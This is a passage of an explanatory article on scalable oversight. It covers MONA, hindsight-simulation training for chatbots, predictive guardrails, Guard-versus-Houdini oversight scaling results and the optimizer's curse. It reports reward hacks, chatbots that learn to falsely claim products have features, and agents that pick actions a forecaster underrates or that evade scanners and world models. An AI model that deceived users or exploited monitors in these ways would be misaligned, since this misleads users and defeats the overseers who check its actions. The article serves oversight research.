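Filan thought the danger arises when an overseer correctly predicts a good-looking result but not the bad way it comes about. An overseer who does not see that a step leads to a high reward will not approve it for that reason, and one who sees the whole plan will reject it. But if an agent sets up a company to pursue a goal, for example, the overseer might correctly expect the company to succeed without foreseeing that it will cheat. Lindner thought this kind of mistake was unlikely when people themselves imagine the consequences, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market. He also said the team had no general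 answer to how an overseer should design approval to avoid it.

### Single-step hacks and the size of a step

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix than multi-step ones, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less chance to reach unfamiliar situations.

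That argument holds only if the steps are small. A step could be one reply in a conversation, one web request or an hour of work. Lindner advises developers to choose the largest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people could not recover. They can estimate that size from the ways the agent might do harm and from tests of how well the overseer judges steps of different lengths. For the server agent, even one deletion is too large a step if nobody has a backup. The team warns that agents far more capable than people might need very short steps, and that nobody would know exactly how short.

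Developers can also keep the step small and train the agent on the rewards from the next M steps, using approval to account for what comes after. A larger M usually makes the agent more capable and more likely to find hacks. In a version of Camera Dropbox where it took two or three boxes to block the camera, M could be larger before the agent began to hack. In practice developers would not know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to choose M cautiously.

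Looking further ahead does not always improve performance, even on the task itself. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and ends with −91. Examples like this prevented the team from proving that short-sighted training rules out long hacks, since an agent can also start a hack by chance because the first part happens to bring a high immediate reward.

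### When to use it

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought reward hacks could still be detected and recommended improving monitoring first, but they warned against using a monitor's findings as a reward in ordinary training. If a profit-seeking agent has learned to make money by emailing ransomware, a penalty from a malware scanner might teach it to compress the code to evade the scanner. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not look more useful to the overseer.

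Lindner says that training chatbots on human ratings of single replies is already close to MONA, since it rewards each reply for how good it looks to a person. MONA would make more difference to agents that work for hours. In the June 2025 interview with Filan, he said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations on such agents but had not achieved them, because multi-step reinforcement learning on language models worked poorly when the project began. He expected such demonstrations to be much easier by the time of the interview. Training this way needs less computation per step, but he thought collecting the approval might more than offset this saving.

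## Showing evaluators simulated outcomes before they rate

An agent trained with MONA can still win approval by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking. A chatbot that gives advice can do the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's judgments, an evaluator rates a reply soon after reading it. But the value of advice depends on what happens when the user acts on it, so the rating relies partly on the evaluator's guess about what will happen, and the reply can influence that guess.

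Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to remove the guess with a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It works as follows:

1. A user consults the chatbot.
2. A language model playing the user decides what to do, such as which product to buy.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the user needed.
4. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the outcome judges the chatbot's service.

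Developers then train the chatbot on these judgments in the usual way. This method needs a simulator only during training, while a predictive guardrail needs one every time the agent acts.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing does not give the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the simulated customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight simulation recommended C.

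Suppose B lacks 8K, and the customer values an 8K television at $2,000 and any other at $500. A customer who believes the false claim that B has 8K expects to gain $2,000 − $1,010 = $990 from buying it, while a customer who hears the truth expects to gain $562 from buying C. The lie therefore gets higher ratings if customers rate immediately. After the simulated purchase, the first customer learns that B was worth $510 less than it cost, so the truthful answer is rated higher.

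The paper's definitions separate two effects of the conversation. Let s be the true state of the world, including the televisions' features, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the expected utility of whatever the customer does next. Then

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z),

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P_W(s | w),

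where b is the customer's belief about the world, and P_W is the world model's estimate based on its own information w. In both formulas, z affects U, because good advice should change what the customer buys. In the foresight value, z also determines which world the customer imagines, so the chatbot can raise that value by making the customer too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes this incentive, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. Developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the transcript were included, the simulator might produce an outcome in which a false claim by the chatbot, such as "B has 8K", is true.

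Even if its errors are independent, the simulator must also be accurate enough for the truth to earn more than a lie. Suppose it gets each television's resolution wrong 20% of the time. The lie then earns an average of 0.8 × (−$510) + 0.2 × $990 = −$210, and the truth earns 0.8 × $562 + 0.2 × (−$938) = $262. A more persuasive lie would earn no more. But if the simulator were wrong more than about 36% of the time, the lie would earn more than the truth.

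Keeping the conversation away from the simulator prevents the chatbot from creating errors, but the chatbot can still exploit existing errors that favour a particular product. If the simulator wrongly treats every television of one brand as having 8K, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand.

The paper's theorem covers another limit, which is how far ahead the evaluator can see. If the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, the resulting comparison between two policies differs from the comparison over an unlimited future by at most

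γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on each further step, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 when the evaluator sees nothing beyond the present, 1.1 after 20 further steps and 0.05 after 50. In the request to delete old logs, a simulation that stopped after a day would show free disk space and miss the audit. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees real outcomes, so it sets no limit on the damage from an inaccurate simulator.

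### The experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The list sometimes left a feature unspecified, which gave the chatbot an incentive to make up the missing information.

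The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the user, the evaluator and the world model. For each setting, the team collected 10,000 training comparisons in which the evaluator chose between two conversations.

They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. A user who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In the television example, buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

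The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. The team used two training algorithms, DPO and PPO. DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. PPO first trains a reward model on the comparisons, then rewards the chatbot for new replies that the reward model rates highly. "Partial hindsight" means the evaluator learned only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement.

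| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A utility score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of users bought something that lacked the feature they needed and would have been better off buying nothing. PPO produced a wider gap between satisfaction and utility than DPO did.

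Hindsight simulation made the advice useful on average, although its utility of 0.18 was still far from the maximum of 1. Satisfaction fell from about 4.9 to about 3.8 on the original five-point scale, so a company that judged its chatbot by ratings at the end of each chat would rank the more useful chatbot lower. In the restaurant and course settings, where the chatbot was Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight simulation raised utility substantially.

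The last row of the table most directly tests the claim about inaccurate simulators. When the chatbot's own model replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator, the simulated outcomes were less accurate, but true utility was still 0.12. This is encouraging for an overseer who has no forecaster better than the agent. The simulation task was easy, though, since it mainly involved determining whether a product had a particular feature.

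Partial hindsight also left room for a subtler kind of misleading advice. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A, at $950, and model B, at $770, both had them. The chatbot said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. From the simulated outcome, an evaluator would learn that A had adjustable racks, but not that B did too. Evaluators given full information about every option, which the paper calls oracle hindsight, could have noticed the omission.

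### The human study

To check the results with people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each one a shopping task with a required feature. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants questioned the chatbot, received replies generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose to keep or return the item, and the study used the share of returns as the regret rate.

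| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so participants could not tell during the conversation which chatbot was misleading them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility. The purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so it measured reactions to learning a fact, not to living with a bad decision for months.

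A second study compared the simulated evaluator, Llama-3.1-70B, with people. Thirty participants judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and the majority agreed with the model on all ten. The model's purchase decisions matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten pairs is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it on all ten.

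### Effects beyond shopping

The team also tested the marketplace-trained chatbots on standard benchmarks for truthfulness and privacy, without further training. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B. Higher scores are better except for sycophancy, which measures how much the model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change.

| Test | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
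|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, avoiding false statements | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval, spotting false answers | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

Training on simulated purchases seems to have made the model somewhat more careful in general. Some of the gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for these tests.

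*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested how training on immediate feedback affects a model's honesty. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B marketplace scenarios and varied what it knew about a requested product feature. When the listing did not specify the feature, the original model claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases, compared with 84.5% after training on immediate feedback. When the listing showed that the product lacked the feature, the training raised false claims from 11.8% to 67.9%.

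The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about what was true. This may help explain why the chatbot's own model was a usable simulator, since a model can make false claims to customers and still simulate outcomes fairly accurately when developers ask for them separately.

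### The disagreement with MONA's developers

In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues cite the hindsight method but disagree with it as a plan for future systems. They classify the problem it addresses as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), a single-step hack that MONA does not prevent. They object that feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones, can reward hacks that take several steps. As evidence, they cite the version of their loan experiment in which approval came from a frozen model's decisions and the hack returned.

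Outcomes can be simulated with either the overseer or the agent finishing the task in the simulator. If the overseer finishes it, the agent gains nothing from starting a hack that the overseer would almost never complete, but it can still benefit from nudging the overseer into completing one unknowingly. If the agent finishes it, a perfect simulator gives the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator at least gives it no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

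Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate, even if those models are not aligned with human values. But Farquhar and colleagues expect greater accuracy to remove one of the few protections that simulation offers over ordinary training.

Both could be right, as the server agent example illustrates. Suppose the agent asks to delete the logs and falsely claims that a backup exists. An overseer who believes the claim will approve, but a simulation that runs through the audit will reveal that the records are missing, so hindsight works better in this case. Now suppose the agent proposes to turn off the alerts before deleting anything, and the simulated outcome includes only the status page a day later. The page shows free space and no alerts, so an evaluator who relied on it would reward the first step of the hack, and the overseer's own judgment of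 that step would work better.

The success of this method depends on whether the simulated outcome shows evaluators what they care about. In the marketplace task, the customer wanted a particular feature, the simulation reported whether the product had it, and the chatbot had no later step in which to interfere with the report. The simulated outcome in the loan task did not show evaluators what they cared about, because the score rewarded the use of nationality.

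This condition is harder to meet for long tasks. An evaluator would have to see the audit as well as the status page, and would need some way to recognise a good result that the agent achieved by improper means. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture the consequences of complex, multi-stage processes, and suggest simulations that adapt to the situation as future work.

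Neither team tested the other's method. The hindsight experiments contain no multi-step hacks, and the evidence against simulated outcomes comes from one two-step task that used an automatic score instead of an evaluator. Later work has not settled the question. Heath built software for comparing sources of approval in Camera Dropbox but left both kinds of simulated outcome for future experiments. The July 2026 version of Liang and colleagues' hindsight paper covers the same three advice settings. A direct test would need a task in which the agent could gain reward either by lying or through a multi-step hack, so that researchers could see which one each kind of feedback encourages.

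## Whether the forecaster must be as capable as the agent

In the shopping experiments, the chatbot's own small model simulated outcomes well enough to improve the chatbot's advice. Judging an agent's actions by forecast is harder, because the agent may have information about those actions that the forecaster lacks.

Suppose a server agent can take any of 1,000 actions that look alike to the forecaster. Twenty are certain to do harm and 980 are harmless. The forecaster gives each action a 2% risk of harm, which is calibrated if actions are picked at random, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows them all. But if the agent can tell the two kinds apart and chooses the harmful ones, every action it proposes will do harm, while the forecast for each stays at 2%.

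An agent whose only goal is to free disk space will choose harmful actions if they happen to free the most, even without aiming to do harm. Its knowledge can also be imperfect. If its own test is only as accurate as the guardrail in the earlier false-alarm example, about 25% of the actions it picks will do harm, twelve times the forecast rate.

Retraining the forecaster on the agent's record would restore calibration but wouldn't solve the problem. The forecast for the whole group would rise to 100%, so the guardrail would also refuse the 980 harmless actions.

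Let x be what the forecaster can see about an action and z what only the agent can see. The forecaster's probability of harm is an average over z. If the agent can choose z, the overseer's real risk may be as high as the largest value of P(harm | x, z) that the agent can find. A more capable agent is more dangerous in this respect because it can usually distinguish more values of z.

### Vinge's principle

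Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, wrote the classic discussion of predicting a more capable agent. *Vinge's Principle*, on Arbital, states that where perfect play is impossible, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play at least as well by making those moves. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected his attempt at a story about a greater-than-human mind, telling him that nobody could write it.

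People can still predict how the game will end. As a chess program gets stronger, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that a calibrated forecast of the moves does not capture who is expected to win. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer who gives each one a 5% chance is certain to be calibrated. A hypothetical player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer makes the same forecast for both players on every turn, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move is probably a good one if Deep Blue plays it and a blunder if RandomBlue does.

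A predictive guardrail avoids part of this problem because it is given the proposed action and only has to predict its effects. The problem returns when those effects depend on what the agent does next. This is one reason forecasts of risk several actions ahead missed more risky actions.

Confidence about the final result also depends on knowing the agent's goal. Everyone knew that Deep Blue was trying to win. An overseer who knows that the server agent is trying to free disk space can be confident that the disk will have space, but learns nothing from this about the audit.

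A reader of Arbital's article objects to the principle on the grounds that a person with unlimited time could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. Arbital also notes that the principle may not hold in a very simple, closed domain, where people may already know the best play.

### Predicting one result instead of finding the best plan

Judging an idea is easier than inventing it, as Lindner told Filan. An agent has to search for a good plan, and with 20 options at each of five steps, there are 3.2 million possible plans. The forecaster evaluates only the plan the agent proposes, and may need to answer only one question about it, such as whether the audit will fail.

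Some results suggest that a narrow forecaster can be small. In the SciWorld tests, a small model trained on recorded runs predicted the next state much more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable in general. The distilled SafePred-8B also kept compliance high, although its test tasks resembled its training data.

A forecaster less capable than the agent can predict the harm from an action only if that harm depends on facts the forecaster can check without repeating the agent's search. For example, it could check that a set of logs is due for audit and has no backup. It may be unable to find a hidden flaw in a long program, because finding the flaw can take as much skill as writing the program.

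The approach also has trouble with actions that start another decision-making process. In Filan's example, the overseer foresees that a company will succeed but not that it will cheat. He adds that a ban on starting such processes would be hard to apply, since even talking with friends is a little like starting one.

A narrow forecaster also misses any harm outside the question it answers. For example, a forecaster that predicts only whether the audit will fail would allow the agent to publish the logs online.

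### Refusing what it cannot predict

A weak forecaster could make up for its ignorance by refusing any action it does not understand. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a version of this idea in which several weaker evaluators restrain a stronger agent. Each evaluator scores the proposed action a and a safe default a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores:

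Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from evaluator i in state s. The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own valuation and λ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose the agent values deleting the logs at 1, compressing them at 0.6 and doing nothing at 0, and the penalties are 1.2, 0.2 and 0. The system deletes the logs if λ is below 0.4, compresses them if λ is between 0.4 and 3, and does nothing if λ is above 3.

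After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the rate of harm the overseer will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm converges to at most α, even if the situations are adversarial. In their tests, weaker evaluators restrained a deliberately misaligned agent on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. The method also substantially reduced ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games, while preserving the agent's reward. The rates of harm were close to the chosen targets.

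The guarantee depends on seeing the loss after each action. If a failed audit is discovered only after three months, and the system records a loss of zero in the meantime, λ will keep falling. Starting from 0.5, it would drop below 0.4 after just over 20 actions, and the system would then delete logs until the first bad result arrived. Even with prompt feedback, the method controls only an average rate, which is not enough if one harmful action could be catastrophic.

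The evaluators don't have to understand the agent's plan, but at least one must score each harmful action differently from doing nothing. If none does, the formula gives the action no penalty, however large λ is. A rule of refusing in cases of doubt has a similar limit, because it blocks an action only when the forecaster's estimate is in doubt. In the opening example, the forecaster has good evidence that 2% of such actions do harm, so the rule wouldn't apply.

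Doing nothing must also be safe. If the disks on the billing servers fill up, refusing every request could stop the company from issuing invoices. The forecaster could pass difficult cases to a person instead, but people get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful as the workload grows. In this model, sending every action to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending a well-chosen share. The result follows from the assumption about fatigue, not from observing real reviewers.

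### More time, tools and samples

The agent may propose an action within seconds, while the forecaster can spend an hour predicting its consequences. This extra time can make up for lesser ability when the forecaster knows what to calculate, as when someone works out Deep Blue's moves on paper. Tools can help too, since a forecaster that can restore a file from the backup doesn't need to guess whether the backup works.

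But the forecaster has to choose the right test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but when their oversight failed, they had not produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. An overseer therefore cannot rely on reviewers to notice when they need to look harder.

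Averaging many samples from a forecaster reduces random error, but it cannot make up for a fact missing from the forecaster's input. If nothing in that input distinguishes the 20 harmful actions from the others, the average of 1,000 samples will still be about 2%.

### Explanations and smaller steps

The overseer can ask the agent for the missing facts. If the agent must name the backup it relies on, the forecaster can test that backup, and the guardrail can block the deletion if the test fails or the agent names none. For this to work, the forecaster must be able to check the agent's claims, and the guardrail must treat silence on an important point as a reason to block the action, because an agent could otherwise leave out the fact that matters while telling the truth about everything else.

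Even a full and honest explanation of a plan may not enable the forecaster to predict its consequences. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares the most difficult cases to showing an 11th-century reader the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. The reader could see every part but would lack the physics needed to tell what the machine does. A forecaster in this position should reject the plan, even though that means losing whatever the plan would have achieved.

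Dividing a plan into smaller steps gives the forecaster less to understand at once. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that feedback on each step of a mathematical argument worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone. However, a proof is correct if every step is correct, while a plan can be unsafe even if the risk of each step is below the threshold, because small risks accumulate over many steps.

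A harmful plan may also contain no harmful step. If the company has three copies of the logs, deleting the first or second is harmless. A forecaster that keeps track of the copies will flag the third deletion. But if a scheduled clean-up removes the third copy, the agent never takes the step that would have been flagged. The forecaster therefore has to track the combined effect of the steps, which brings back some of the difficulty that smaller steps were meant to remove. Agents in the sandbox tests by Zhao and colleagues also broke rules even after the gate had checked individual actions.

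### How oversight changes with the capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a weaker model does against a stronger one that tries to defeat it. The researchers called the overseeing model the Guard and its opponent Houdini, and had language models of varying ability play both roles in four games. They rated each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena.

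A gap of 400 points in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the general gap is 400 points.

| Game | Guard's task | Who gained more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
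| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. These figures suggest that a large gap in general capability is a serious problem for an overseer.

However, they are estimates from straight lines fitted to the results, and the Backdoor Code games themselves were less discouraging. Even the strongest Houdinis did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. Engels and colleagues warn that these backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so more capable models may have had little room to hide them better.

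The estimates also assume that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose the strongest model is 500 points above the trusted model in general ability, its rating as Houdini is 300 points above the trusted model's rating as Guard, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The formula then gives direct oversight about a 15% chance of success. With one model in between, each step has a 43% chance, and both succeed about 18% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the overall chance to about 16%. In other settings, nesting raises the chance from about 5% to about 95%, but it appears not to help when Houdini has the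 advantage at equal general ability.

A large gap in ability need not matter if the Guard already plays perfectly. Engels and colleagues tested this with a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and always brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21 wins however intelligent the opponent is. Once models had found this strategy, greater general ability gave them no advantage.

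The four larger games do not establish how a forecaster would do against a real agent. The researchers prompted the Houdinis to be deceptive, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently. The Guards also had to catch an opponent in open-ended play, while a forecaster may be able to check a particular fact. *The Oversight Game* draws a similar lesson from earlier research, in which weak language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the gap between them became too large.

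### AI forecasters and expert people

If general forecasting skill were enough, an overseer could choose from several strong AI forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

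The human forecasts date from 2024. The institute extends the comparison to later questions with a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts the limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

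AI systems have also performed close to the level of the best human forecasters in direct competitions. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also finished second and fifth, with people third and fourth.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a closer contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance, down from 20.03 a year earlier. The top four individual forecasters were still people. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding weak bots made the team worse.

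### From world events to an agent's actions

Some of this skill should carry over. "Will the auditors ask for logs more than a year old?" is much like a tournament question, and a system that is good at finding precedents might answer it well. But whether a particular backup works depends on private facts about one server that don't appear in the news.

ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price for questions taken from prediction markets. An overseer forecasting the effects of a new command on a company's server would have no such price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the market price, and that none had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

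Time horizon is another difference. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in March 2026 that most of the questions resolved by then had the shortest horizons. Developers can also test an AI forecaster on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, but a company with no record of harmful deletions has no comparable cases to test it on.

The most important difference is who chooses the questions. Tournament organisers do not search for events that a particular forecaster will get wrong, but an agent may end up doing so. The forecaster in the opening example has an average Brier penalty of 0.0196 on actions picked at random. On the actions the agent picks, the penalty is 0.98², or about 0.96, where the worst possible score is 1. A tournament measures something much closer to the penalty on random actions.

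The tests by Zhao and colleagues are more relevant because they concern agents' actions. Some models with lower overall accuracy had steadier recall of risky actions at longer horizons than more accurate models. Replacing the agent's own forecaster with a different model did not remove the tradeoff between safety and task completion. These results don't directly measure how well tournament skill transfers, because ForecastBench and the guardrail tests used different questions and largely different systems. But they give an overseer good reason to select a forecaster by the harms it detects rather than by its rank on a general leaderboard.

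### Knowledge of the harmful cases

The forecaster needs enough knowledge to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones wherever the agent can, but the evidence does not show that it must match the agent's general ability. In the earlier notation, P(harm | x, z) must stay below the overseer's threshold for every z that the agent can find among the actions the guardrail allows, not just on average.

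This standard can be easy to meet. Suppose the 20 harmful actions are deletions on servers with broken backups. A short script that tries to restore a test file can identify them as well as the agent can, even though the script cannot plan or write code. Once the script's result is part of x, the agent's other abilities don't help it get those deletions approved, provided it cannot tamper with the script.

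The standard is harder to meet when nobody knows all the ways an agent could do harm. Restricting the agent helps because the forecaster then has fewer cases to know about. In an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice playing a chess program cannot imagine all its possible moves but knows that it will not knock over the board. Similarly, an agent without access to email cannot email the auditors a false explanation.

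An agent that can run any command, use the internet and talk to staff has no such clear limits. A more capable agent is more likely to find a harmful action that the forecaster's designers never considered. General ability then matters again, because the overseer needs it to discover which harms the forecaster should look for.

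## How selecting and training against forecasts exploits their errors

An agent that searches for actions a forecaster will approve tends to find actions whose risk the forecaster has underestimated. This can happen even if the agent has no private knowledge and no wish to mislead, because picking the most favourable of many forecasts favours those that are too optimistic.

Suppose an agent has many ways to free disk space, each with a 6% risk of harm. The forecaster is right on average, but each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A guardrail that blocks actions with a forecast risk above 5% would wrongly allow about 16% of these actions. If the agent collects forecasts for ten actions and proposes the one with the lowest forecast, the guardrail would allow it 82% of the time.

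| Actions compared | Average error in the best forecast | Average forecast risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 4.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.5% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 2.8% | 6% |

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is weaker when the options differ in true value. In a 2007 correction to their simulation with three options, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85σ if the options are equally good, 0.54σ if each option is better than the next by σ, and 0.07σ if the gap is 3σ.

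A blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the chosen option may still be the best one available, and that the mistake is in the estimate of its value. That is reassuring for an overseer who only ranks plans. But a guardrail compares the estimate with a threshold, so an overly optimistic estimate can let a harmful action through.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes what the true values are likely to be, before choosing. If the prior for the risk is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, a forecast v becomes

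m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (v − m).

Suppose the overseer believes that such actions have an average risk of 6%, and σ is again one percentage point. If τ is also one point, a forecast of 3.5% becomes 4.75%, which is still below the 5% threshold, so the guardrail allows the action. If τ is half a point, the same forecast becomes 5.5% and the guardrail blocks the action. The decision therefore depends on how much the overseer thinks the risks vary.

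The correction leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged when they are all equally noisy and share a prior, but it can change the choice when some are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had an exact label of 50. The other nine each contained 45 coins, but their labels had large random errors, and the highest of those labels was 60.

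Other readers of that post asked where the prior should come from, and one objected that a correction based on earlier estimates might hide earlier mistakes. Mudd and colleagues (2025) address this problem for companies that use the same online experiments to choose a change and to measure its benefit. Their Bayesian correction includes an adjustment for each experiment to make the result less sensitive to the prior. A company with thousands of experiments can estimate a prior from them, but an overseer judging a new kind of action has few comparable cases.

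### Agents trained inside a learned world model

Training searches for much longer and teaches the agent to repeat whatever scored well. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward noise that averages zero does not bias a standard training method, and that its effect shrinks as the agent practises more. But an error that recurs whenever the agent enters a particular situation does not average out, so training can teach the agent to seek that situation.

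Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration in *World Models* (2018). They trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play in a version of the video game Doom, then trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside that model. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but neither trick worked in the real game.

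The researchers could make the world model more random by raising a setting called the temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the game, so at low temperatures the agent had learned nothing useful, even though it looked almost perfect in the world model. The 0.10 row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it seems, because the simulated monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so the agent did not have to find a flaw in the model. The result still shows how badly a score inside a world model can mislead an overseer.

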